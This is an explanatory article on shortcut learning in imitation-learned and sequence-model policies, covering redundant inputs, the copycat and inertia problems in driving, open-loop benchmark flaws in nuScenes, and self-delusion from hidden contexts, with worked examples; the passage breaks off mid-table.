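# Shortcut learning in sequence-model policies: how redundant inputs and spurious temporal correlations mislead agents

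## Policies that act on histories, and what counts as a shortcut

Shortcut learning is a trained model's tendency to rely on a feature that accompanies the right answer in the training data but does not determine it. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives the usual example, from image recognition, of networks that label cows correctly on pasture but fail on a cow at the beach because they had learned to detect mostly the grass.

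Shortcut learning also happens in systems that choose actions, such as robots and game-playing programs. These systems often receive the same information from more than one input, such as a camera and joint sensors, or the current image and the images just before it. They may then learn to depend on an input that stops being reliable as soon as the system acts on its own or somebody moves a camera.

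### Observations, actions and policies

At each step, an agent receives an observation, such as a camera image, and chooses an action. The policy is the learned function that maps what the agent has observed to its next action.

There are two common ways to train a policy. One is reinforcement learning, which works by trial and error. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) applied it to seven Atari games. The observations were the screen's pixels, the actions were the legal game commands, and the reward was the change in score. Training raises the expected return, which is the sum of future rewards. The Atari paper gave later rewards less weight. The agent's current policy determines which screens it sees, so it also shapes the data for the next round of training.

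Behavioural cloning trains a policy without rewards. A demonstrator performs the task, and the policy learns from the recorded pairs of observations and actions to predict the demonstrator's action. *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning* (2021) describes this as reducing imitation to simple supervised learning. Vision-language-action models, which are large robot policies that map camera images and a written instruction to actions, are typically trained this way. A rollout is an episode in which the learned policy chooses the actions. Plain behavioural cloning involves no rollouts, so a low training loss is no evidence of how the policy will behave once its own actions determine what it observes next.

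### Why a policy needs a history

A still image of the video game Pong shows where the ball is but not where it is heading. This is an example of partial observability, where the current observation is not enough to determine the right action. Robots often face this problem. In *ActMem*, Dong, Niu and colleagues (2026) give the example of a block hidden under a cup, which changes the right action even though the cup looks like any other. They also have a robot pull tissues from a box, where no single image shows how many it has already pulled. *When Plans Change, Remember* (2026) makes the general point that identical observations can require different actions, depending on an earlier cue or on how far the task has progressed.

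The remedy is history conditioning, which means giving the policy past observations as well as the current one. *μVLA* (2026) added a small memory, carried from step to step, to a vision-language-action model that had used only the current observation. On five simulated tasks that require memory, average success rose from 0.42 to 0.84. A little of that gain came from a change in how data was fed in during training, which alone raised the memoryless model's average to 0.48. On a task where the robot must recall which of five colours it saw at the start, the corresponding success rates were 0.09 without memory and 0.93 with it.

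Policies receive their history in several ways:

- **Stacked frames.** Mnih and colleagues joined the last four screens into one input. Four is still the default for Atari agents, according to *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025).
- **A recurrent network.** The network receives one frame at a time and keeps an internal state between steps. *Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs* (2015) tried this on a version of Pong in which the screen goes blank at random half the time, so that the network had to carry the ball's position and velocity across the gaps.
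- **A transformer.** This architecture processes a whole window of steps at once. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, fed in the last 30 steps for most of their Atari games. Each step contributed the state, the action and the return still to be earned, so past actions were themselves part of the input.
- **A diffusion policy.** The policy starts from random noise and refines it into an action chunk, a run of several future actions predicted at once. The name describes how actions come out. The history enters as a condition on the refinement and can come from any of the other designs. Dong and colleagues use a close relative called flow matching: ten refinement steps produce sixteen actions, and the robot executes ten of them before it plans again.

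All of these are sequence-model policies when their input is a sequence of past observations, with or without past actions and rewards.

### Two inputs that always agree

A history that supplies what the current image lacks will also repeat much of what the image contains. An input is redundant if, in the training data, it adds no information about the right action beyond what the other inputs provide. *Divide-and-Remember* (2026) measures the value of a memory m by I(a; m | o), the information that m carries about the action a beyond what the current observation o provides. A memory is redundant if this quantity is zero in the training data, but the quantity may be nonzero on other data.

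Suppose a robot arm must reach for a target on its left or right. Let u be the target's side, with −1 for left and 1 for right, so the correct action is u. In every demonstration, a lamp happened to stand on the same side as the target. Let v be the lamp's side, coded the same way. The policy computes its action as w₁·u + w₂·v, and training adjusts the weights w₁ and w₂ to reproduce the demonstrations.

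Since u = v throughout training, the output is always (w₁ + w₂)·u, and every pair of weights with w₁ + w₂ = 1 has zero loss. More demonstrations of the same kind don't change this, because u = v in those too. Now suppose somebody moves the lamp, so that u = 1 and v = −1, but the right action is still 1.

| w₁ (target) | w₂ (lamp) | Training loss | Action when u = 1, v = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
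| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | −0.6 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

With weights of 0.2 and 0.8, the arm moves left, away from the target, yet those weights are consistent with the demonstrations. Gradient descent, the standard training procedure, changes each weight in proportion to its contribution to the error. Here the two contributions are equal at every step, so w₁ − w₂ keeps its starting value. That difference is the action in the last column, so the demonstrations have no influence on that action.

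### Spurious correlations, shortcuts and interventions

The link between the lamp and the action is a spurious correlation, which is a statistical link in the training data that does not hold when one of the linked variables changes independently. An intervention, written do(v), makes such a change by setting v from outside instead of observing its value. In the training data, seeing the lamp on the right is excellent evidence that the target is there too, but moving the lamp to the right does not move the target.

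A shortcut is a learned rule that relies on a spurious correlation and works only while that correlation holds. Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs in training and those in use. It exposes a shortcut only when it breaks the correlation. A policy that follows the lamp may still work with a new table, as long as the lamp and the target stay together.

The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) defines shortcuts in terms of a task and the input features relevant to solving it as intended. A correlation between any other input feature and the target is spurious, and a shortcut occurs when a model bases its decisions on such a correlation. Under this definition, even a perfect correlation, like the lamp's, can be spurious.

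In *Fidelity-Aware Data Composition for Robust Robot Generalization*, Tong, Chen and colleagues (2025) write the ideal for a robot policy as P(a | u, v) = P(a | u). In their picking example, u is the object's shape and pose, and v is a background texture that always appeared with the object. Given u, changing v should not change how the policy acts.

These definitions depend on a judgement about which features are relevant. The survey illustrates this with its running example of sorting birds into waterbirds and landbirds. If the aim were to sort them by habitat, the background would be the relevant feature and the plumage the spurious one. For policies, the judgement is often easier to check, because one can move the lamp and see whether the right action changes.

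The survey also separates correlations that exist in the world from those created by how people collected the data. Waterbirds appear on water more often, but a photographer's signature that occurs only on the waterbird pictures is an accident of collection, as is the lamp. Better sampling can remove the accidental correlations, but it will reproduce those that exist in the world.

### Correlations across time and across inputs

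A correlation across time links something earlier in the episode to the next action. Demonstrators mostly move smoothly, so each action is usually close to the one before, and a policy that receives the history can score well by repeating the last action. The classic example is a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes, which predicts further braking but is not a reason to brake.

A correlation across inputs links things the policy receives at the same moment, such as an object and its background. Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) deliberately created one with a real robot arm in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*. They fine-tuned π0, a vision-language-action model, on 20 demonstrations of one instruction filmed by the left camera and 20 of another filmed by the right. Both target objects were always on the table. When the arm received the second instruction with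 the left camera's view, it carried out the first instruction.

The two kinds fail for different reasons. A policy that follows the camera keeps working as long as the laboratory stays the same, but one that repeats its last action can fail even in the room where the demonstrations took place. During a rollout, the history contains the policy's own actions instead of the demonstrator's, so one wrong action becomes an input that makes another more likely. In reinforcement learning, the agent's habits can even create the correlation, an effect known as policy confounding.

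### What breaks the tie

If the demonstrations don't determine the weights, the result depends partly on how easily training picks up each input. Xing and colleagues analyze this for a linear model that starts from zero weights. The first gradient on each weight equals, up to a constant factor, the covariance between that input and the action, so an input on a larger scale gets a proportionally larger first update. If the lamp signal is twice the size of the target signal (v = 2u), training from zero ends at w₁ = 0.2 and w₂ = 0.4, and the lamp supplies 0.8 of the output. With the lamp flipped, the action is again −0.6, here because of a difference in units rather than a deliberate choice of bad weights.

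In larger networks, how easily a feature is learned depends on more than its scale. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a feature's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the answer) from its availability (how easily a network extracts it from the input). They built synthetic data with two features that each gave the right answer 90% of the time, and networks relied more on the more available one. When the gap in availability was large enough, networks relied more on the available feature even if it was less predictive. This bias grew with network depth.

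Hermann and colleagues also found that linear models were relatively free of this bias, which seems to conflict with the gradient argument. The likely explanation is that their two features sometimes disagreed in training. One linear rule then fits the data best, and rescaling an input cannot change it. When two inputs never disagree, no single linear rule is best, and the inputs' scale determines which one the model learns.

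The other influence is the range of the training data. In the lamp example, a single demonstration with u = 1, v = −1 and action 1 adds the condition w₁ − w₂ = 1, which together with w₁ + w₂ = 1 leaves only w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0. Counterexamples are less effective in real networks. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) analyses linear networks on data in which most examples carry the shortcut and a minority contradict it. The networks learn the shortcut faster, and it keeps more influence on the output after training converges, provided the examples within each group vary enough. A network can fit the exceptions in its training set and still get new exceptions wrong. The result concerns classification, not control, but behavioural cloning has the same supervised form.

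A modest amount of the right data can still greatly reduce a policy's reliance on a shortcut. Xing and colleagues added demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both cameras. Reliance on the shortcut, which human raters scored from 0 to 1, fell from 0.6 to 0. Success on the swapped pairings of camera and instruction rose from 0.2 to 0.75. The new demonstrations made the camera a poor predictor of the instruction without including any of those pairings.

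### Overfitting and harmless simplification

Overfitting means that a model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones from the same source. The standard check is to test the model on held-out data. A model that relies on a shortcut passes this check. Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons in the other two corners. The network did well on held-out pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the positions changed, because it had learned location instead of shape. For a policy, the held-out data are demonstrations. The lamp stands beside the target in these too, and the demonstrator's last action predicts the next, so a low validation error cannot rule out either kind of shortcut.

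Ignoring an input is not in itself a fault. Geirhos and colleagues note that an object recogniser should ignore where the object is in the picture. *Divide-and-Remember* similarly lets memory discard whatever is not needed to reproduce the expert's action. A policy can safely ignore information that would not change the right action anywhere the policy has to work.

It can be hard to tell whether recent observations are enough to determine the state, even in a setting as well studied as Atari. *Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs* found no game among those it considered that required more than the last four frames, so ignoring older frames would do no harm. However, *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* notes that changing the number of stacked or skipped frames has a large effect on performance, and concludes that Atari is better treated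 as partially observable.

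## Copying the previous action in imitation learning

A driver who brakes at a red light keeps braking for hundreds of camera frames and then accelerates for hundreds more, so a cloned policy can predict almost every action by repeating the previous one, regardless of the light. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, called this the copycat problem. They proposed that it arises when both the demonstrator's actions are strongly correlated over time and the observation history makes the last action easy to recover.

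The second condition often holds even when the last action is not a separate input. Two successive images show how far the car moved between them, and a speed reading carries much of the same information. Once a network has recovered the last action, repeating it brings the training loss close to zero. The remaining errors occur at the few steps where the action changes, which are too rare for training to move the network far from copying.

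### A thousand steps of driving

Suppose a driver either brakes or accelerates at each of 1,000 recorded steps and switches between the two 20 times. A policy that always repeats the driver's previous action is wrong only at the 20 switches, so it scores 98%. A second policy ignores the history and chooses the right action from the current view of the road 95% of the time, with its mistakes spread evenly. It makes 50 mistakes instead of 20, but on average it gets 19 of the 20 switches right. Held-out recordings from the same driver contain switches at the same rate, so the first policy scores higher on those too.

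In a rollout the ranking reverses, and the copying policy makes more mistakes than the road-reading policy. Suppose the car starts at a red light and the lights change on a schedule, so that accelerating is right on about half the steps. The copying policy now receives its own previous action as input. It brakes on the first step and repeats that action for all 1,000 steps, about 500 of them wrongly. The road-reading policy still makes about 50 scattered mistakes, provided that none of them takes the car into an unfamiliar situation.

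A policy that receives both the driver's last action and the same 95% accurate reading of the road is most accurate when it always repeats the last action. When the two inputs disagree, either the driver is switching and the reading is right, which has probability 0.02 × 0.95 = 0.019, or the driver is carrying on and the reading is wrong, which has probability 0.98 × 0.05 = 0.049. The second case is more than twice as likely, so repeating the last action is the better choice. Using the reading improves accuracy only if the reading is more than 98% accurate. Better optimisation would not stop the policy from copying, because copying is the most accurate rule given these inputs.

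The calculation also implies that the last action would be redundant only for a policy that could read the road perfectly. A policy with imperfect vision can use it to help predict what the demonstrator will do next, but that information stops being valid once the policy is driving instead of the demonstrator.

### Causal confusion as first diagnosed

De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, described such failures as causal confusion, in which a learner mistakes a correlate or an effect of the demonstrator's action for its cause. They illustrated this with a dashboard light that turns on when the driver brakes. Two identical networks are trained to drive, one on images of the windshield and dashboard and the other on the same images with the dashboard masked. Both reach a low training loss, but the first learns to brake only when the light is on,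 and it drives worse on the road than the second despite having more information.

A policy can copy the previous action from a single image, because the brake indicator light in the image records that action. For the human driver, P(brake | light) is high, but P(brake | do(light)) is no higher than usual, because turning on the light doesn't cause the driver to brake.

Beyond the brake-light thought experiment, de Haan and colleagues ran experiments on five standard tasks: MountainCar, in which a weak car must build up momentum to climb a hill; Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot; and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. They trained identical networks on the same demonstrations, with and without the previous action. In MountainCar and Hopper, the previous action was an extra number among the inputs, and the comparison network received random noise in its place. In the Atari games,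 it was a small symbol drawn on the screen.

All the policies reached near-zero error on held-out demonstrations. As the number of demonstrations grew, the policies without the previous action as an input earned rewards that approached the demonstrator's. Policies given the previous action either needed many more demonstrations to reach that level or failed completely. In Pong, the policy given the previous action had the lower held-out loss but earned less reward when it played.

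These comparisons are clean because only one input differs, but the researchers added the shortcut themselves. They also cited driving experiments from *Monocular Plan View Networks for Autonomous Driving* (Wang, Devin and colleagues, 2019) as evidence from a more natural setting. That group trained policies on 2.5 million frames from the video game Grand Theft Auto V, with the game's navigation system as the demonstrator. The policies received the front view and an overhead plan of nearby vehicles and pedestrians. In one variant, the plan also showed where the car had recently been.

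Adding the past positions improved perplexity on held-out data from 0.989 to 0.834 (lower is better), but driving got worse. The average distance between interventions fell by 46%, interventions per 100 metres rose from 1.30 to 2.94, and collisions per 100 metres rose from 3.38 to 6.49. Both effects also appeared when the plan always had north at the top instead of the direction of travel. Collision counts varied widely between rollouts, so the size of the harm is uncertain, but driving got worse in both versions.

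Wang and colleagues attributed the result to overfitting to the demonstrator's data. The held-out score improved, however, so this wasn't overfitting in the usual sense. They had disturbed the demonstrator's controls every 30 seconds so that the data would include recoveries from error, but this did not prevent the damage.

### Cars that stay stopped

In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) found a version of the problem in a policy that received no history as input. Its inputs were one camera image, the car's current speed and a navigation command such as "turn left at the next junction". Without the current speed, the policy could not tell whether to accelerate or brake to reach the speed it should have.

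In the demonstrations from the driving simulator CARLA, a car stopped at a red light almost always remained stopped in the next frame. The cloned policy associated low speed with not using the throttle. It stopped too often and then had trouble starting again, which Codevilla and colleagues called the inertia problem. They counted an episode as an inertia failure if time ran out and the car had not used the throttle for at least the last eight seconds.

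Codevilla and colleagues trained policies on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of driving, and the share of inertia failures rose with the amount of data. In most conditions, the policy trained on 10 hours performed best. More data need not help, because copying would score 98% in the 1,000-step example however long the recording, if switches stayed equally rare. To explain why more data can hurt, they suggest that extra hours of ordinary driving add little variety and mainly reinforce the most common behaviour.

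The random seed also affected how the policies failed in dense traffic. Of two policies trained with the same data and settings but different seeds, one was prone to rear-end collisions and the other tended to stop when there was no danger. Training the network to also predict the car's speed from the image reduced the inertia problem but did not eliminate it.

### Measuring how much a policy copies

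Poor driving after good offline scores is only indirect evidence of copying. Wen and colleagues looked for copying directly in six simulated bodies that have to walk, run or reach. They hid the velocities and gave each policy the joint positions from the last two time steps. From those positions, the policy can infer roughly how fast each joint is moving, which it needs, but also its previous action.

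The researchers then trained a separate small network to predict a policy's next action from only its previous nine actions. If cloning produced copycats, the clones' actions should be easier to predict this way than the demonstrator's, and they were on all six tasks. The prediction error for the clone was about a third of the demonstrator's on HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, and less than a thirtieth on Humanoid. Some HalfCheetah clones never started moving, and a Walker2d clone fell because its right knee stayed extended when it should have bent.

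Clones with more predictable actions also earned less reward relative to the demonstrator. This correlation is weak evidence by itself, because there are only six data points and a robot that has fallen over behaves predictably whatever caused the fall. Better evidence comes from their remedy, a training method that removes excess information about the last action from the network's features. It made actions less predictable and raised reward on every task.

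In the same experiments, dropping the history usually made the policy worse. The two-step policy did better than a policy that saw a single time step on five of the six tasks. On HalfCheetah its reward was 820 against −38, with the demonstrator at 1,336. On Walker2d it was 592 against 363, but the demonstrator reached 2,428. The history supplied velocities the policy needed, but the copying that came with it offset part of the benefit.

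### How one error becomes the next input

If a copying policy brakes once without reason during a rollout, its next input shows a car that has just braked. In the demonstrations, recent braking strongly predicted further braking, so the policy brakes again, and the following input also predicts braking.

*Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two routes by which a policy's actions feed back into its later inputs. An action changes the state of the world, which the policy then observes, and the action may also enter the next input directly as part of the history. The first route exists for every policy that acts. Both cause covariate shift, in which the distribution of inputs changes while the right response to each input stays the same.

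The expected number of bad steps can grow with the square of an episode's length. Suppose a policy makes an error with probability ε at each of T steps and never recovers from its first one. An error at step t makes the remaining T − t steps bad too, so the expected number of bad steps is about εT²/2. With an error rate of one in 10,000 and 1,000 steps, that is about 50 bad steps per episode, compared with 0.1 if every error lasted only one step.

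Whether a cloned policy suffers from this depends on realisability and coverage. Realisability means that the policy class can reproduce the demonstrator's behaviour exactly. Coverage is the extent to which the demonstrations include the states and histories that the policy will meet in rollouts. Spencer and colleagues measure coverage by C, the largest ratio of how often the policy visits a state to how often the demonstrator did. They also use u, the most that a single departure from the demonstrator's action can worsen performance. These quantities define three regimes.

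| Regime | Policy can match the demonstrator | Coverage | Extra cost of plain cloning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Yes | Not the obstacle, given enough data | Near zero, since ε can approach zero |
| Goldilocks | No | Every state appears, so C is finite | At most TCuε or T²ε, whichever is smaller |
| Hard | No | Some states never appear, so C is infinite | Up to T²ε |

In the easy regime, ordinary cloning with plenty of data and a sufficiently flexible network is enough. In the hard regime, no method can avoid the quadratic growth in the worst case without going back to the demonstrator, as DAgger does by repeatedly asking what to do in states the learner has reached. The regime in between can be mistaken for a safe one.

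The 1,000-step example belongs there if the network can't read the road with more than 95% accuracy. The critical situation, a green light when the last action was to brake, occurs at 10 of the 20 switches, or 1% of the demonstration. It makes up about half of the steps in the copying policy's rollout, which gives C = 50. If each wrong action has a cost of 1, then u = 1 and the bound TCuε is 1,000 × 50 × 0.02 = 1,000. The bound therefore doesn't rule out an error at every step, even though the demonstrations contain the critical situation.

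Spencer and colleagues prove that a learner with a simulator can do better here without new demonstrations by giving more weight to demonstrated states that its own policy visits often. Weighting the ten critical steps 50 times as heavily raises the copying rule's error from 2% to about 50%, which makes reading the road the better rule.

### Is it a problem of causality?

Spencer and colleagues reject de Haan and colleagues' causal diagnosis, which treats the previous state and action as a confounder, a common cause of what the policy sees now and what the demonstrator does now. They argue that a confounder causes problems when it is hidden, and that every relevant variable in these experiments was visible. In their view, cloning would learn the correct rule given unlimited data covering every combination of inputs. They attribute the failure to finite data or to a policy class that cannot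 represent the demonstrator, but accept that a truly hidden cause would be a different problem.

The worked example supports them on this point, since it has no hidden variable and copying works better only because the road reading is imperfect. In practice the two positions are closer than they sound, because "every combination of inputs" includes a brake light that is on when the driver does not intend to brake. This rarely happens in ordinary driving, so recording more hours adds few examples.

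Their objection to the early benchmarks is stronger. They ran plain cloning with 25 demonstrations on seven common control tasks, and it mostly performed close to the demonstrator. On Walker2d, for example, its average reward was 5,349, against the demonstrator's 5,496. Its weakest result was on Ant, a four-legged robot, where it scored 3,353 against 4,186. They also repeated experiments in which earlier papers, including that of de Haan and colleagues, had reported weak results for cloning, and got reasonable results after improving the optimisation and changing the type of model. Better training could therefore have prevented some of the harm from the planted shortcuts.

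This is consistent with the measurements by Wen and colleagues, who hid part of the state. Plain cloning earned 92% of the demonstrator's reward on Spencer and colleagues' fully observed Hopper, and 16% on the Hopper without velocities. The set-ups differ in other ways too, so the comparison is rough, but the difference is in the direction the theory predicts. When part of the state is hidden, the policy can no longer match the demonstrator exactly, so the task is no longer in the easy regime.

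### Planners that barely needed a camera

In 2023 a similar shortcut turned up in how researchers scored self-driving systems. A common test used nuScenes, a collection of about 1,000 recorded driving scenes from Boston and Singapore. A planner received the sensor data and predicted the car's path over the next three seconds. Researchers scored it on the average distance between its predicted path and the human driver's, and on the share of predicted paths that hit something. This is open-loop evaluation, in which the planner's output never affects what it sees next, as it would in the rollouts used for closed-loop evaluation.

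In *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*, Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023) tested a small network on the nuScenes benchmark without camera or laser-scanner data. Its 21 inputs were the car's recent positions and headings, its velocity and acceleration, and a command to turn left, turn right or go straight. Its average error was 0.29 metres, compared with 0.37 for VAD and 1.03 for UniAD, two leading camera-based planners. Its collision rate was 0.19%, compared with 0.14% for VAD, a difference of two or three samples out of 4,819. Zhai and colleagues called their model an "impractical toy" and directed their criticism at the benchmark.

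Two features of the set-up inflated the toy model's results. The command was derived from the path the driver went on to take, so it leaked part of the answer, although other planners used the same convention. The recent positions came from a human driver, whose past path may reveal where that driver was heading. *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2023) removed the past positions and kept only the command and the "ego status", the car's own velocity, acceleration and turning. It scored its blind network, Ego-MLP, and the camera-based planners with the same implementation of the metrics, and added a measure of how often the predicted path crosses the edge of the road.

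| Planner | Average error (m) | Collisions (%) | Road-edge crossings (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go straight at current speed | 0.83 | 1.08 | 8.62 |
| Ego-MLP, no camera | 0.35 | 0.37 | 2.93 |
| UniAD, cameras only | 1.03 | 0.77 | 1.93 |
| UniAD, cameras and ego status | 0.46 | 0.37 | 1.59 |
| VAD, cameras only | 1.25 | 1.09 | 3.82 |
| VAD, cameras and ego status | 0.37 | 0.33 | 2.47 |

The blind network matched the best camera-based planners on the two established measures, and those planners did well only when they also received the ego status. On the new measure, the blind network fell behind them. It could do well on the established measures because 73.9% of nuScenes consists of driving straight ahead, where continuing as before is nearly always right.

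Li and colleagues then tested which inputs VAD relied on. When they replaced all its camera images with blanks, its object detection failed completely, but its average path error rose only from 0.37 to 0.46 metres. When they kept the images and set the speed input to zero, the error rose to 6.16 metres.

The test with blank images is more informative than the one with false speed readings. Any competent planner needs the vehicle's speed to predict where it will be in three seconds, so a false reading should cause a large error. The collision rate also rose with blank images, from 0.33% to 0.54%, so VAD was using its cameras in a small number of scenes. Those scenes barely affect an average taken over mostly straight driving.

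### What the driving benchmarks did next

The first response, *NAVSIM* (2024), was a benchmark built from a larger set of recordings, without the scenes in which simply holding speed and direction already scored well. The filtering cut that trivial policy's score from 79% to 22%, while the human drivers' score rose from 91% to 95%. NAVSIM also simulates the planned path for four seconds and scores it on collisions, leaving the road, progress, safety margins and comfort, rather than on its distance from the human path. On this benchmark, blind policies could no longer compete with those that used sensors.

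NAVSIM still evaluates only one plan per scene, so a planner never has to respond to the results of its own actions. The survey *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) therefore classes it as open-loop evaluation with better metrics. NAVSIM's filtering reduces the benefit of copying the previous action, but a single four-second plan can't show that a car would brake and never start again.

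The second version addressed part of this gap. Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, rendered artificial camera views from places where the car might have ended up, up to two metres to either side of the human's path and at various distances along it. They scored each planner on the original scene and again on these views, giving the most weight to the views nearest to where its first plan led. Across 83 planners, this two-stage score explained 80% of the variation in closed-loop results, compared with 70% for a single-stage score. A planner's distance from the human path explained almost none of the variation.

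Cao and colleagues present this as a test for both causal confusion and recovery from errors. It should test recovery better than causal confusion, because the motion history attached to each artificial view comes from a human drive. The planner therefore never receives a history of its own mistakes, which is the input that keeps a copying policy stuck.

Fully closed-loop tests provide that input, and by 2026 they were a common addition. *ManeuverFlow* (2026) supplements NAVSIM with 288 dangerous scenes reconstructed from recordings, in which the car replans from newly rendered views as it moves. *Do Better Visual Representations Always Lead to Better End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2026) pairs the second version of NAVSIM with HUGSIM, a photorealistic simulator in which other vehicles react to the car. False speed readings have also become a routine check. *Decoupling Scene Perception and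 Ego Status* (2025) applied noise to the speed input on NAVSIM and in closed-loop driving, and *CausalVAD* (2026) used readings of zero and 100 metres per second as a stress test.

*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) found no correlation between distance from the human path and closed-loop driving scores, though it compared only seven methods. Yet planners in the UniAD and VAD line are still evaluated mainly by path error and collision rate on nuScenes, according to *Physics-Grounded Causal Auditing of End-to-End Driving Planners* (2026).

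## Treating its own past actions or good luck as evidence

Spencer and colleagues accepted that a cause hidden from the policy would be a different problem from the ones they studied. Swamy (2022), in *Causal confounds in sequential decision making*, gives the example of a self-driving car whose sensors miss a stop sign that the human driver saw. The car might still infer from the slowing cars around it that it should stop, but only by gathering evidence over several steps. The policy therefore needs a history, which during a rollout includes its own actions.

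A sequence model can mistake its own actions for evidence about the world, an error that Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, call self-delusion. Their simplest example has two closed boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model trained on recordings of this expert learns, correctly, that whichever box the expert opens contains the prize. When the model has to choose without knowing where the prize is, it picks a box at random. It then predicts with certainty that this box contains the prize, although the probability is one half.

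### The wrong update and the right one

Let θ be the hidden context, such as the position of the prize, a an action and o the observation that follows it. For recordings of the expert, Bayes' rule gives

P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) · P(a | θ) · P(o | θ, a).

The middle factor is the probability that the expert would choose a in context θ. It belongs in the formula because the expert knew θ. If the policy chose the action without knowing θ, the choice carries no information about θ, and the correct rule treats it as an intervention:

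P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) · P(o | θ, a).

The policy still learns from what happens after its action, but not from the fact that it chose that action. To pick its next action, it can draw a context at random, in proportion to each context's probability, and do what the expert would do there, a method called Thompson sampling. Ortega and colleagues note that this converges to the expert's behaviour under broad conditions.

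Suppose two contexts, A and B, are equally likely, and the expert picks the matching action 90% of the time. The policy picks its first action by coin flip and gets A. If it treats that action as if the expert had chosen it, it gives context A a probability of 0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9. If the second action is also A, the probability rises to 0.81 / (0.81 + 0.01), or about 0.99. The policy has observed nothing about the context yet, so the correct probability is 0.5 both times.

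The error also makes the second A more likely. Under the wrong rule, the policy repeats its first action with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so it behaves like an expert in a context chosen by a coin flip.

Without feedback, treating its own past actions as evidence does not lower an agent's average accuracy, since no policy could be right more than half the time. It does harm when the agent gets feedback. Suppose a signal after each action indicates whether the action matched the context, and is correct 75% of the time.

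| What the policy has done and observed | Probability of A, wrong rule | Probability of A, correct rule |
|---|---|---|
| Chose A once, no feedback | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Chose A twice, no feedback | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| Chose A once, negative feedback | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Chose A twice, negative feedback both times | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Chose A three times, negative feedback each time | 0.96 | 0.04 |

If the policy wrongly treats its own choices as evidence, each choice of A multiplies the odds of context A by 9, while each negative signal only divides them by 3. The policy therefore becomes more certain of context A as the evidence against it accumulates.

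The policy recovers reliably only if the feedback is more accurate than the expert. Once the policy is almost certain of the wrong context, its own actions move the log odds in the wrong direction by an average of (0.9 − 0.1) · ln 9 per step. Feedback that is correct with probability q moves them in the right direction by an average of (2q − 1) · ln(q / (1 − q)). The two balance at q = 0.9, which is the expert's accuracy, so a more accurate expert would raise the threshold for recovery.

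Ortega and colleagues tried both rules on a five-armed bandit, a game in which the player repeatedly chooses one of five levers, called arms, to pull. The best arm paid out 75% of the time and each of the others 25%, and the expert pulled the best arm 60% of the time. The paper shows three runs of 20 pulls for each rule. Under the wrong rule, one run found the best arm, another pulled an inferior arm 19 times, and the third pulled a different inferior arm 14 times. Under the correct rule, all three runs pulled the best arm at least eight times in the last ten pulls. Six short runs are only an illustration, but they match the calculation.

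### Why more recordings do not help

Spencer and colleagues' remedy in principle is unlimited data covering every combination of inputs, which works only when the right response to each input stays the same. When the context is hidden, the best response to a history depends on who chose the actions in it. A history of choosing A and getting negative feedback is moderate evidence for context A if the expert made the choice, but evidence for context B if the policy did. A network trained only on the expert's histories learns the first interpretation, no matter how many there are.

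Ortega and colleagues propose a training method called counterfactual teaching. The policy samples its own action, which enters its memory and affects what happens next. The expert, who knows the context, then shows what it would have done, and training raises the probability of that action. The policy learns to respond to histories that contain its own guesses. The procedure resembles DAgger but has a different purpose. DAgger helps less as the policy gets better at predicting the expert, but the bias from a hidden context remains even with a more flexible network.

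The method needs an expert available during training. With recordings alone, the policy's sampled action will sometimes differ from the recorded one, and the rest of the recording then no longer applies. Switching to another recording that begins with the sampled action doesn't help, because its hidden context may be different. Ortega and colleagues conclude that learning from recordings alone requires assumptions about the hidden variable, and they leave the problem open.

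### Imitating an expert who knows more

Robotics researchers often train an expert in simulation with full access to the state, then use it to teach a policy that has only sensors. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, studied when this works. They compared off-policy methods such as behavioural cloning, which train only on the expert's histories, with on-policy methods, which also use the policy's own rollouts. An on-policy method can query the expert for the right action at each step or adjust the policy until its rollouts resemble the expert's.

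Their first experiment was a five-armed bandit in which one arm was correct and each pull produced a signal indicating whether the chosen arm was the correct one. They varied how often the expert made mistakes and how often the signal was false, and ran 100 trials of 2,000 steps. The on-policy learner matched the expert at every setting except where the signal was false exactly half the time and so carried no information.

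A small change in either error rate could switch the off-policy learner between success and failure. When it failed, it repeated its first random choice for all 2,000 steps, so it was right in only a fifth of the episodes. It tolerated more false signals when the expert made more mistakes, which matches the two-context calculation above. Both learners computed their probabilities directly from the formulas, so a shortage of data or a weak network cannot explain the failure.

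Swamy and colleagues then prove bounds on the gap between the expert's average reward per step and the policy's, as the episode grows without limit:

| Method | Bound on the average gap |
|---|---|
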